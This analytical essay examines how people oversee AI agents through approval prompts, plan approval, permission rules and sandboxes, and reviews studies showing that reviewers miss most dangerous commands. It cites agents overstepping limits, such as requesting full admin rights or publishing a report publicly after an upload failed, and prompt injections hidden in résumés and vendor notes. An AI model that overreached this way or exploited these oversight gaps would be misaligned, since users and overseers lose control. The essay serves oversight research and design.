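On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which serve individuals and smaller organisations (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). People who had already chosen another default could keep it. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, which Anthropic said would give administrators time to review the change. That review period was short, since *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) describes auto mode as the general default by 28 September. According to Anthropic's documentation, it is now the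 default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, though administrators can still turn it off.

The biggest change for people who don't write code came in late October, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps, including Cowork, on Pro, Max and Team plans. On Enterprise plans, new Cowork tasks still start in manual approval, except in the Chrome side panel. So individuals get the new default, while large companies mostly keep manual approval in these apps, even though they often have security staff who could assess an automated reviewer.

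In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) writes that he had moved all of his own work to auto mode by June, knowing what it did and accepting the risk. He saw the August change to the default differently, because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

### When the users aren't programmers

Programmers can often undo an agent's mistakes. They have version control, tests that show whether the code still works, and colleagues who review changes before release. Anthropic acknowledged in February that these make an agent's work on software unusually easy to supervise, and that checking its work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. It also notes that the safety data in its August announcement is specific to Claude Code, although it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products.

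Even the enthusiasts in Vorwerck's customer stories make exceptions. Zhou goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, so he can check each comment before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't like Claude acting for him when he communicates with someone. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each action by hand when working on live systems. Sending messages and changing records that other people rely on are everyday tasks for an office worker.

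Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* similarly advises users to stay close, or consider manual approval, for work involving money, messages sent in their name or important files. The expense claim involves all three. Yet Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, advertises an agent that keeps working after the user closes the laptop.

People who don't program have little basis for approving or rejecting a shell command, so an automated reviewer may well judge it better. But they can tell whether an email is going to the right hotel and whether they meant to send it. Replacing their approval with automated review makes most sense for technical steps and least sense for actions where the right choice depends on what the user wants.

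Cowork's approval settings can be misleading. A user can mark a connected tool, such as one that sends email, as "Needs approval", but in auto mode that tool runs without asking unless the automated check flags the action as risky. A tool marked "Always allow" normally skips even that check, unless its maker has labelled it destructive. To be asked every time, the user needs a separate setting called "Always ask", which Anthropic is still rolling out. Someone who chose "Needs approval" before the default changed could reasonably think they had already chosen to be asked every time.

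People are also connecting more sensitive accounts. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* announced a test feature that lets individual subscribers in the United States link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude to see their balances and ask about their spending. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, but it also standardised their workflows and collects data on what the agents do. Magnussen said that letting everyone build their own workflows without that data "would be very dangerous". Someone using Claude at home usually has no one else watching for problems.

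## The case for approving plans and limiting access in advance

Manual approval and automated review both check one action at a time. Some designers would rather have the user set the scope of the work at the start and leave the individual steps to the agent. The employee would decide what the expense claim should contain and which folders and accounts the agent may use, and could then work on something else.

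The user can set the scope by approving a plan, limiting the agent's access, or doing both. A plan works only if the model follows it. Limits on access are closer to gates because software enforces them.

### How plan approval works

Anthropic added a Plan Mode to Claude Code as an alternative to dozens of separate approval prompts. Claude first shows the user a plan, which they can edit, reject or approve. Claude starts only after the user approves the plan, and then works through the steps without asking about each one, though the user can still interrupt at any point.

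For the expense claim, the plan might have five lines: transcribe the photos in the receipts folder, find the hotel bill in the inbox, sort the costs into categories, submit everything as one claim, and delete the photos. The employee could strike out the last line, add that the minibar was a personal expense, and mention that a manager had approved the expensive hotel. This takes about a minute, and the agent hasn't yet done anything that would have to be undone.

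A plan also shows how the steps fit together. An employee who is asked to approve the deletion of 12 image files may not realise that they are the only evidence for the claim. The connection is easier to see when a plan lists the deletion right after the claim's submission. People who can't read a shell command can usually read a plan, although a vague line such as "tidy up the folder" can hide a deletion just as well as a command can.

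Anthropic says users most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy. Microsoft has adopted a similar principle for agents on Windows. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) says that users should be able to review the steps, approve the plan and monitor the work, and that agents must be able to ask for a decision when they need one.

### What the rejection rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people review plans more carefully. Users clearly don't approve plans by reflex, but the gap could have other explanations.

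Plans may be wrong more often than single steps, because a plan contains many decisions and a user may reject all of it over one bad one. Suppose users object to 3% of single steps, and each step is independent. They would then object to something in about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). The whole gap could therefore arise even if people gave each line of a plan no more thought than they give a prompt.

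People may also use plans for harder tasks, where there is more to disagree about. And they may reject a safe plan for other reasons, such as its use of the wrong library. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous plans users approved. So the 39% isn't a detection rate (the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops).

The figure still helps in deciding where to direct a person's attention. Users turn down a plan 13 times as often as a single request. If that's because plans are wrong more often, it's a good reason to show them to users. But a plan takes longer to read than a request, so the advantage per minute is smaller. A rare refusal of a single command could also prevent something much worse than a poor plan.

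### Permission rules for each tool

Permission rules let the user make some decisions once instead of every time. Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a meeting with three colleagues. Reading the calendar is set to "always allow", so the agent can look through two weeks of appointments and compare free slots without asking. Sending an invitation is set to "needs approval", so when the agent chooses Thursday at 2 p.m., the software holds the invitation until the user has checked the time and the guest list. Deleting appointments is set to "block", so the agent can't make room on Thursday by removing something else. The whole task might take twenty actions, but the user has to approve only the invitation, which is the only action other people will notice.

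This works well because reading a calendar and sending an invitation are separate tools with very different consequences. It works less well for very broad tools such as Python commands, or when the agent operates the calendar by clicking on the screen.

The rule has to be narrow enough to match what the user meant. Anthropic describes a case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the whole cloud account. The automated reviewer caught it. A rule that let the agent assign roles would have permitted the mistake. A rule that let it assign only read-only roles would have stopped it, but few people would think to write such a narrow rule before seeing the mistake.

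Reading isn't always harmless either. An agent that sees a medical appointment in the user's calendar could mention it in an invitation to explain why Wednesday won't work. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can also hide instructions for the agent in it. "Always allow reading" is therefore safest when the agent has few ways to send out what it has read.

### Limits set by the environment

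A sandbox doesn't depend on the agent behaving well. Microsoft argues for this kind of limit because it assumes that any agent "will eventually do the wrong thing", either because an attacker misleads it or because it goes wrong on its own. On that assumption, the agent must also be unable to change or remove the limit.

Microsoft's October 2026 post *Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the website's code. It may also need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site runs, but it should not change them. Without a boundary, the agent might break the site by changing those settings to finish faster. A boundary blocks any attempt to change them, whatever the model's reasoning.

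The main advantage of a sandbox is that it limits what an agent can do even when nobody is watching. It also works regardless of why the agent went wrong. If Summer Yue's agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, losing her instruction would have done no harm.

But a sandbox limits only the damage done inside it. Microsoft sells a service called Windows 365 for Agents, which runs the agent on a separate PC in the cloud. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that if an attacker takes over the agent, the damage stays on a disposable machine. That is true of damage to the machine's own files, but an email or a false expense claim that the agent sends from the machine still reaches its recipient.

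### The Windows agent workspace

In October 2025, Microsoft announced the "agent workspace", the most complete attempt to build such limits into an ordinary PC. It is a contained area of Windows in which an agent can use apps and files while the person carries on working. The first agent to use it was Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls through apps much as a person would. People in Microsoft's early-testing programme for Windows began to receive Copilot Actions in November. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) suggested using it to sort vacation photos, organise downloads or extract information from a PDF.

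The agent gets its own account on the computer, without administrator rights. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) compares sharing files with this account to sharing them with a family member or coworker who has an account on the same PC. The separate account also means Windows can tell the agent's actions apart from the user's. One odd effect is that anyone who tried to shut down the computer while Copilot was working might see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC".

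The agent also has its own desktop in a separate session, where it can open and operate apps with only limited access to what the user is doing. This keeps the user and the agent from trying to control the same mouse, and makes it harder for the agent to pick up a password that the user is typing.

The agent can ask for access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first version, switching on the feature made all six available to agents. An update in December 2025 made Windows ask for consent by default and gave each agent a settings page with three choices: allow always, ask every time and never allow. The agent can also use any folder that is open to every account on the PC, and any app installed for all users.

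The six named folders hold most of what many people keep on a computer. The three choices appear to apply to all six folders as a group. An employee who wants the agent to read receipts in Documents would also have to give it access to the tax returns in Documents and the family photos in Pictures. The agent gets permission to change files as well as read them, so it could also delete the receipts.

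The whole feature is off by default, and only an administrator of the PC can turn it on. The setting then applies to everyone who uses the computer, including other administrators and people with standard accounts, so one person may be deciding for a whole family that shares a PC. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* drew attention to this shared setting and to Microsoft's advice that only people who understand the security implications should enable the feature.

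Besides setting the boundary, Microsoft let users watch Copilot Actions work and take over at any time. The agent "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps or important decisions.

### From the workspace to containers

Microsoft's support page still described the workspace as a preview in mid-2026. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a related feature for developers and IT departments, became generally available that October. Developers or administrators list the files and network destinations that a piece of work requires, and Windows enforces the list while the agent runs. The agent can't change the list to give itself more access.

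Microsoft described two main kinds of container in June. Process isolation puts a boundary around a program, such as code the model has just written, while leaving it in the user's own session. This is fast, but Microsoft acknowledged that it could be "overly limiting" for agents that need their own desktop. Session isolation, which is much closer to the agent workspace, gives the agent a separate account and keeps it away from the user's screen, clipboard and keyboard. The first release was to support only non-interactive sessions, which presumably wouldn't suit an agent that works by clicking through apps.

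OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw were among the agents that supported MXC in October, and Microsoft expected Claude Code to follow (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*). An agent that supports MXC doesn't necessarily run entirely inside a container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's own session, while its commands and generated code can run inside containers. According to the same page, "human confirmation can remain part of the workflow for sensitive actions".

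So by late 2026 Windows had working containers for agents, but mainly developers and administrators decided what went in them. This makes sense for a company, where specialists can write a careful policy once for thousands of employees. A home user depends much more on limits the agent's developer chose.

### When the work leaves the plan

A plan can cover only what the agent and the user know at the start, which leaves out surprises like the nightly cap.

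The usual reply is that the agent should ask again when the work departs from the plan. Anthropic trains Claude to do this by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing pausing over assuming. Claude has to distinguish between gaps it can fill by looking something up and questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. On complex tasks, Claude checks in roughly twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This is encouraging, but complex tasks raise more questions anyway, and the figures don't show whether Claude paused at the right moments.

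The agent also has to notice when it departs from the plan. An overeager agent might treat "submit the claim" as permission to split the hotel bill in two. Limits on access can catch some departures without relying on the agent's judgement. If the employee hasn't given it access to the company's shared drive, it can't fetch the expense policy without a new permission. But fetching the policy is harmless, and the same limit wouldn't stop the agent from splitting the bill, which requires only the expense site it can already use.

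Designers could catch more by turning parts of the plan into limits that software can check, such as one claim, on one site, for no more than $1,140. Pattie Maes's CD-selling agents already had limits like these. Such limits work well for amounts, dates and recipients, but they help much less with a requirement like describing the hotel bill honestly.

### Exceptions and usefulness

An agent that can't access anything is safe but can't do its job, so every sandbox needs exceptions. The expense agent needs the receipts folder, the inbox and the expense site, and later the shared drive. But the agent can also use each exception to do harm if it makes a mistake or follows a prompt injection. A connection that lets it upload receipts, for example, will usually let it upload other files too.

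One of Anthropic's internal incidents shows how much depends on the choice of exceptions. Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A sandbox that allowed only the internal drive would have stopped this. But programmers use code-sharing sites all day, and a sandbox that let the agent use them for its normal work might well have let the report through. (Here too, the automated reviewer stepped in.)

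Some sandboxes are also easier to break out of than others. Microsoft notes that AI models are getting better at escaping them, and it plans to offer small virtual machines, which isolate the agent more strongly, for riskier work. These would help against an agent that tries to break out, but not against one that misuses access somebody gave it on purpose.

If designers respond with very narrow limits, they remove the reason for system-wide access. An agent confined to the receipts folder can add up the costs but can't file the claim. *Microsoft Execution Containers* describes customers who feel they must either give agents unrestricted access or block them and lose the benefit. If those are the only options, many people will probably choose unrestricted access.

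A better answer is to limit access by task. The same agent could use the inbox and expense site for an hour this morning and the photo library this afternoon, without having access to all three at once. Microsoft's principles for the agent workspace similarly call for permissions that are "granular, specific and time bound". The agent could list the access it needs alongside its plan, so the employee approves both together.

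The user must still notice when an agent asks for too much, as in the billing case. But a request for "full administrative control" would look out of place next to the task "set up read-only billing access", and the user would compare the two once, before the work starts. Task-by-task access is harder to arrange for an open-ended request like "sort out my inbox", where neither the user nor the agent can say in advance what the work will involve.

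Millward reports that when agents in Microsoft's containers reach a limit, they will be able to explain why they can't complete the task, choose a safe alternative or, where the product supports it, ask the user or an administrator for help. Codex can instead pass such requests to an automated reviewer. Asking the user brings back approval prompts, but only for actions outside the limits. If the limits fit the work so poorly that the agent reaches them every few minutes, the employee is back to constant prompts.

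### Permitted steps that add up

Mitchell and colleagues' warning that safe-looking steps can combine into harm also applies to permission rules. Suppose the employee lets the agent read the inbox and fill in forms on the expense site. To justify the hotel bill, the agent copies an email thread into the comments on the claim, including a remark about a colleague's illness. The agent was allowed to read the thread and write the comment, but the employee never agreed to tell the finance department about the illness.

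The problem gets worse when several agents share the work. Anthropic points out that Claude increasingly hands parts of a task to "subagents", other copies of Claude that work in parallel, so the user no longer has a single sequence of actions to follow. One copy might read the private thread and summarize it, and another might write the comment from that summary. In April 2026, Anthropic was still exploring how to give users a clear view of such work.

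Software can directly cap some totals, such as how much an agent spends in a day or how many people it contacts. It could also change the rules as the work goes on, for instance by requiring approval for any outgoing message once the agent has read private email. That rule would catch the comment about the illness, but it would also prompt the user in almost every expense task, because nearly all of them involve reading private email. Another approach, tested in a user study, is to show people the cumulative consequences of the agent's actions.

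For the expense claim, the simplest precaution is to hold the finished claim for approval and show it next to the original plan. An employee who compares them should be able to see that the plan had one hotel bill and the claim has two.

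## Do people catch a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

Holding the finished claim for approval protects the employee only if the employee notices the second hotel bill. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click through by reflex. Some surely do, but we can't tell how many from the approval rate, because it depends mainly on how many requests deserve approval.

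Claude Code users approve about 97% of prompts, but that rate doesn't show how often they catch dangerous actions. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that one, while users refuse about 30. Those 30 might include the dangerous request, or they might all be harmless commands that the user found pointless, so the detection rate could be 100% or zero.

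A rising approval rate is just as hard to interpret. An earlier Anthropic post reported a rate of 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, but the agent may also have started making better requests, or the two figures may cover different users.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. But they didn't measure the code's quality directly, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

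To measure attention, researchers have to plant a danger and see whether people stop it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor, for what they were told was a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did nothing dangerous, because only the text had changed.)

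Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well at any session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. It's much less certain that the testers behaved as people do on their own computers, since nothing they cared about was at risk. A tester who understood that a command would delete a folder might have let it through to finish the job. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Real users would probably catch more than 13.6% with their own files at stake, though the study can't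 show how much more. Even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

Because each tester saw only one planted danger, the result could mean either that one tester in seven reads every prompt carefully and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, an employer could find the careful people and have them do the reviewing, but that wouldn't help in the second. The testers also had no chance to learn from a mistake.

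The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. It could also be partly due to which testers were still being counted. People who approve everything instantly get through more prompts in an hour, so the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the dangerous prompt's position at random. Fatigue from the session also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, although years of clicking through prompts elsewhere might.

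Anthropic had an interest in the answer, since it published the study in the announcement that made automated review the default. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which is some protection. But the announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. A command to erase the disk is much easier to spot than one that uploads a file of passwords under an innocent name. The comparison is also with a typical user, and Anthropic had earlier called the switch to automated review "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully.

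Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found similarly low awareness in *Are You Sure?*, in which 303 people did realistic jobs with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one job, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong. The study measured whether people became suspicious on their own, which is harder than judging an action that a prompt shows them.

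### Earlier experience with security warnings

Windows Vista, released in 2007, had a feature called User Account Control that asked users for permission before a program could make changes requiring administrator rights. Users found the prompts annoying. Microsoft reported in 2008 that users approved about nine in ten of them, concluded that many were answering out of habit, and cut the number of prompts in Windows 7. This approval rate is as ambiguous as Claude Code's, but Microsoft's explanation fits earlier psychological research. Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people watching for signals miss more of them over time. Research on the "cry-wolf effect" found that people respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites both findings as background to its study of code reviewers. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026)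 draws on research that found people are also more likely to miss a signal when signals are rare. A person approving an agent's commands has all three problems, because the session is long, many requests are harmless and very few are dangerous.

In a 2012 study of Android's permission screens by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, 17% of participants paid attention to the screens while installing an app. Only 3% of online survey respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

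*Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Felt, examined more than 25 million security warnings shown to users of Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's, contrary to the common assumption at the time that users ignore security warnings whatever the design. But Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a problem with a website's security certificate.

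The contrast within Chrome suggests that whether users heed a warning depends partly on the warning. Malware warnings were usually right and named a threat people could understand. Certificate warnings often appeared because a harmless site was misconfigured, and few users could tell which ones mattered. An approval prompt for a shell command is much more like a certificate warning.

Refusing is also harder with an agent, because it may hold up work the user asked for, while someone who turns back from a malware site can usually find another site. Good warning design can probably help users catch more of an agent's dangerous actions, but the browser figures are a poor guide to how many more.

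### Changing what the prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests the design of approval prompts. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

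The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six that were legitimate and six that violated the user's instructions.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
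| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals were about 12 points lower when people saw exact details, such as the file and the recipient, and about 11 points lower still when they also saw the original instruction and the log. The study added the instruction and the log together, so its results don't show which of them helped. The instruction would be much easier to display, so it would be worth testing alone.

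The fourth interface connects the same facts in one sentence, which states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation. Reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests with it than with the log, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more, so connecting the facts may have made no difference. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 requests with each interface.

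For the expense claim, a prompt of this kind might read, "This submits one hotel stay as two bills, each below the nightly cap." An employee needs no technical knowledge to object to that. But the sentence has to come from a trustworthy record, because an agent that has been misled would write a misleading description. Hossain and colleagues built a separate monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. In their own test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer may never learn about the ones it misses, and a confidently worded but incomplete description could make the action look safe.

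The better prompts also take longer to review and lead people to refuse more harmless requests. In the earlier case of 1,000 requests with one dangerous one among them, moving from the short description to the consequence statement would, at the study's rates, raise the chance of stopping the dangerous request from 45% to about 76%. It would also raise the reviewing time from about 4.5 hours to over nine, and the number of harmless requests refused from about 83 to about 142. The added time and refusals would be far too much for routine commands, but they could be justified for submitting a claim or sending money.

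Those rates probably wouldn't carry over exactly to real use. Half the requests in the study were malicious, and reviewing them was the volunteers' only job. Real users see far fewer malicious requests, and they see them while trying to get something else done. They would refuse fewer harmless requests but probably miss more dangerous ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

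### Everyday actions in plain language

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Every action was described in plain language, and seven of the 18 went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of those that the tasks required.

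Some of the actions counted as "overreach" here are very mild. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have been glad of the help. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions. More worryingly, 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

A second group saw only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven overreaching ones, because a model had already let the rest through. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the people who saw everything, which suggests that the number of prompts wasn't the main problem. But 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone much, so this doesn't rule out fatigue over a working day.

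Yan's third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day. They were asked less often than the group that had to approve every action, but they approved more of the overreach they were asked about (66.8% against 40.3%), perhaps because they felt their rules had already dealt with the risk. Some of the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so dropped out of the comparison, but this can't explain the whole gap. For example, 31 of the 35 people in the group were asked about a $12 travel insurance policy, and 19 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 35% in the group asked about every action.

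### How people ration their attention

Developers' accounts of how they handle prompts are more flattering than the 13.6%. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

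But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if people recognise these requests, which may explain why people who think of themselves as careful still miss dangerous commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which doesn't show what the script will do. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the reported incidents. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval.

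Having something concrete to inspect seems to help. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to passwords without close review. Still, 64% of all respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, and the rate was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

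Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Something else about these developers probably explains it, since it would be odd if learning about incidents made people careless. But the finding gives little reason to hope that more warnings about AI risk would make people review actions more closely.

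For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about how they decide when to check its work. Participants described adjusting their effort to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and how well the AI had done so far. One said they wouldn't use an answer directly for high-priority work, and another admitted to being "more mindless" in a rush. Some knew they were cutting corners and thought it reasonable, while others realised only when something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

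The same researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. The code passed the basic checks supplied with the task, and participants knew that those checks didn't cover everything. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Almost everyone did some extra checking, but in about a third of cases these checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example, and unlikely to expose the defect.

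This study tested how well people review finished work, so its 39% success rate isn't comparable with the detection rates for prompts. But it shows that people's performance can change quickly. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had really done, and fixed 51% in the next three, though practice may account for some of the improvement. Alertness may also fade fast. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, an agent that usually behaves well will get very little scrutiny by the time it does something dangerous.

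### People, numbers or prompts

People can stop bad actions. Ordinary volunteers stopped about three-quarters of them when they had the right information, and people from outside the software industry stopped more than half of an agent's overreach when given only plain descriptions. The 13.6% figure comes from testers who were busy with another task, saw a raw command and had no particular reason to expect trouble.

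The evidence is strongest that the content of a prompt affects whether people catch a dangerous action, because Hossain and colleagues changed the content while keeping the decisions the same. The evidence that the number of prompts matters is weaker. Detection fell as Anthropic's sessions went on, but it was already poor near the start, and the people in Yan's study did no better with fewer prompts. The rarity of danger could matter more than the number of prompts. If an agent asks 50 times and is wrong only once, people learn that checking is a waste of time. The most likely explanation is that uninformative prompts and rare dangers make each other worse, because people who can't tell which requests are risky have to read all of them closely, and nearly all of that reading is wasted.

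An experiment could separate these causes. Participants would work with an agent on a task they cared about, and the last permission request would be dangerous. One group would get five requests, a second would get 50 with only the last one dangerous, and a third would get 50 with ten dangerous ones spread among them. Half of each group would see the raw command, and the other half would see its effect in plain language beside their original instruction. A separate group would only review the commands.

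If even the people who only reviewed missed most of the dangerous commands, the main problem would be a lack of knowledge. If plain language helped in every arrangement, designers should start with the wording of the prompt. If people who got five requests did clearly better than everyone who got 50, the number of requests would be the likely cause. But if people who saw ten dangerous commands among 50 requests did as well as those who got five requests, and much better than those who saw one among 50, the cause would be the rarity of dangerous commands.

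About 250 people in each of the six combinations would be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 15% from one of 25%. The total would be about 1,500 people plus the reviewers, which is not vastly more than Anthropic has already hired. The researchers should also count how many harmless requests people refuse. Otherwise, a prompt that scares people into refusing every request would look like the best design.

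## Does seeing what the agent does give a person control?

People who miss a dangerous prompt might still catch the problem if they can see the rest of the agent's work. Most products let them do this in some way, and companies usually call it transparency. The word covers three quite different things:

- A live view shows the agent's clicks and typing on the screen as they happen.
- The agent's own account is a log, explanation or summary that the model writes about its work.
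- A stored record is what software saves automatically, such as a full transcript or a list of commands, so that someone can inspect it later.

A person can turn any of these into control only if they notice that something is wrong, understand what it means, and can still stop or reverse it. Someone who manages each step 80% of the time would prevent only about half of the harm (0.8³ is 51%). Summer Yue, for example, noticed and understood that her agent was deleting her email but couldn't stop it from her phone.

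Suppose the expense agent splits the hotel bill in two. A live view shows this while the employee can still stop it, but only helps if they are watching. The agent's summary is much quicker to read, but it may include only "entered hotel costs". The stored record contains both bills, but the employee may not open it until after the finance department has paid them.

### Watching the agent work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested live supervision against dark patterns, deceptive designs that lead people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. They built 16 websites modelled on well-known shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. One site had a pre-ticked box that shared the user's data, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping cart.

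Twenty-two people each did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. Nobody told them that the study was about manipulation. As supervisors, they watched a recording of Operator at work, shown next to its written plan. They could pause the recording, let it run to show approval, or skip the task to show disapproval.

Averaged across the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. By Tang and colleagues' own figures, supervision helped in ten tasks, although they write that it helped in 14. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation either way, and in the remaining two, the supervisors did slightly worse.

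Operator deserves some of the credit for the improvement. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five tasks say the most about what the person added:

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that assume consent | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
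| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Supervisors avoided these five manipulations 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. That is a real benefit, but each rate comes from only 10 to 12 people, so the apparent decline for registration, from 4 of 10 people to 3 of 12, means very little.

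Supervisors often escaped a manipulation they hadn't identified by ending the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This was a sensible way to supervise in the study, where stopping had no downside, but an employee who stops the expense agent at every surprise has to finish the claim by hand. Every task contained a manipulation, so the study couldn't measure how often people would stop an agent for no good reason.

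Supervision also seems to have narrowed people's attention to whatever Operator was doing. One participant said of the products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of trash bags and realised only on returning to the site that they might be a smaller size. Supervisors reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when people worked alone. The interviews are better evidence of narrowed attention than these percentages, because the gap is small enough to be chance and Operator sometimes went straight past the manipulation, which left supervisors less to notice.

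The display took effort to follow. Eight people described switching between the written plan and the screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had done something. One assumed that it had picked a product for being the cheapest. People trying to work out what the agent is doing have less attention left to notice the manipulation on the page.

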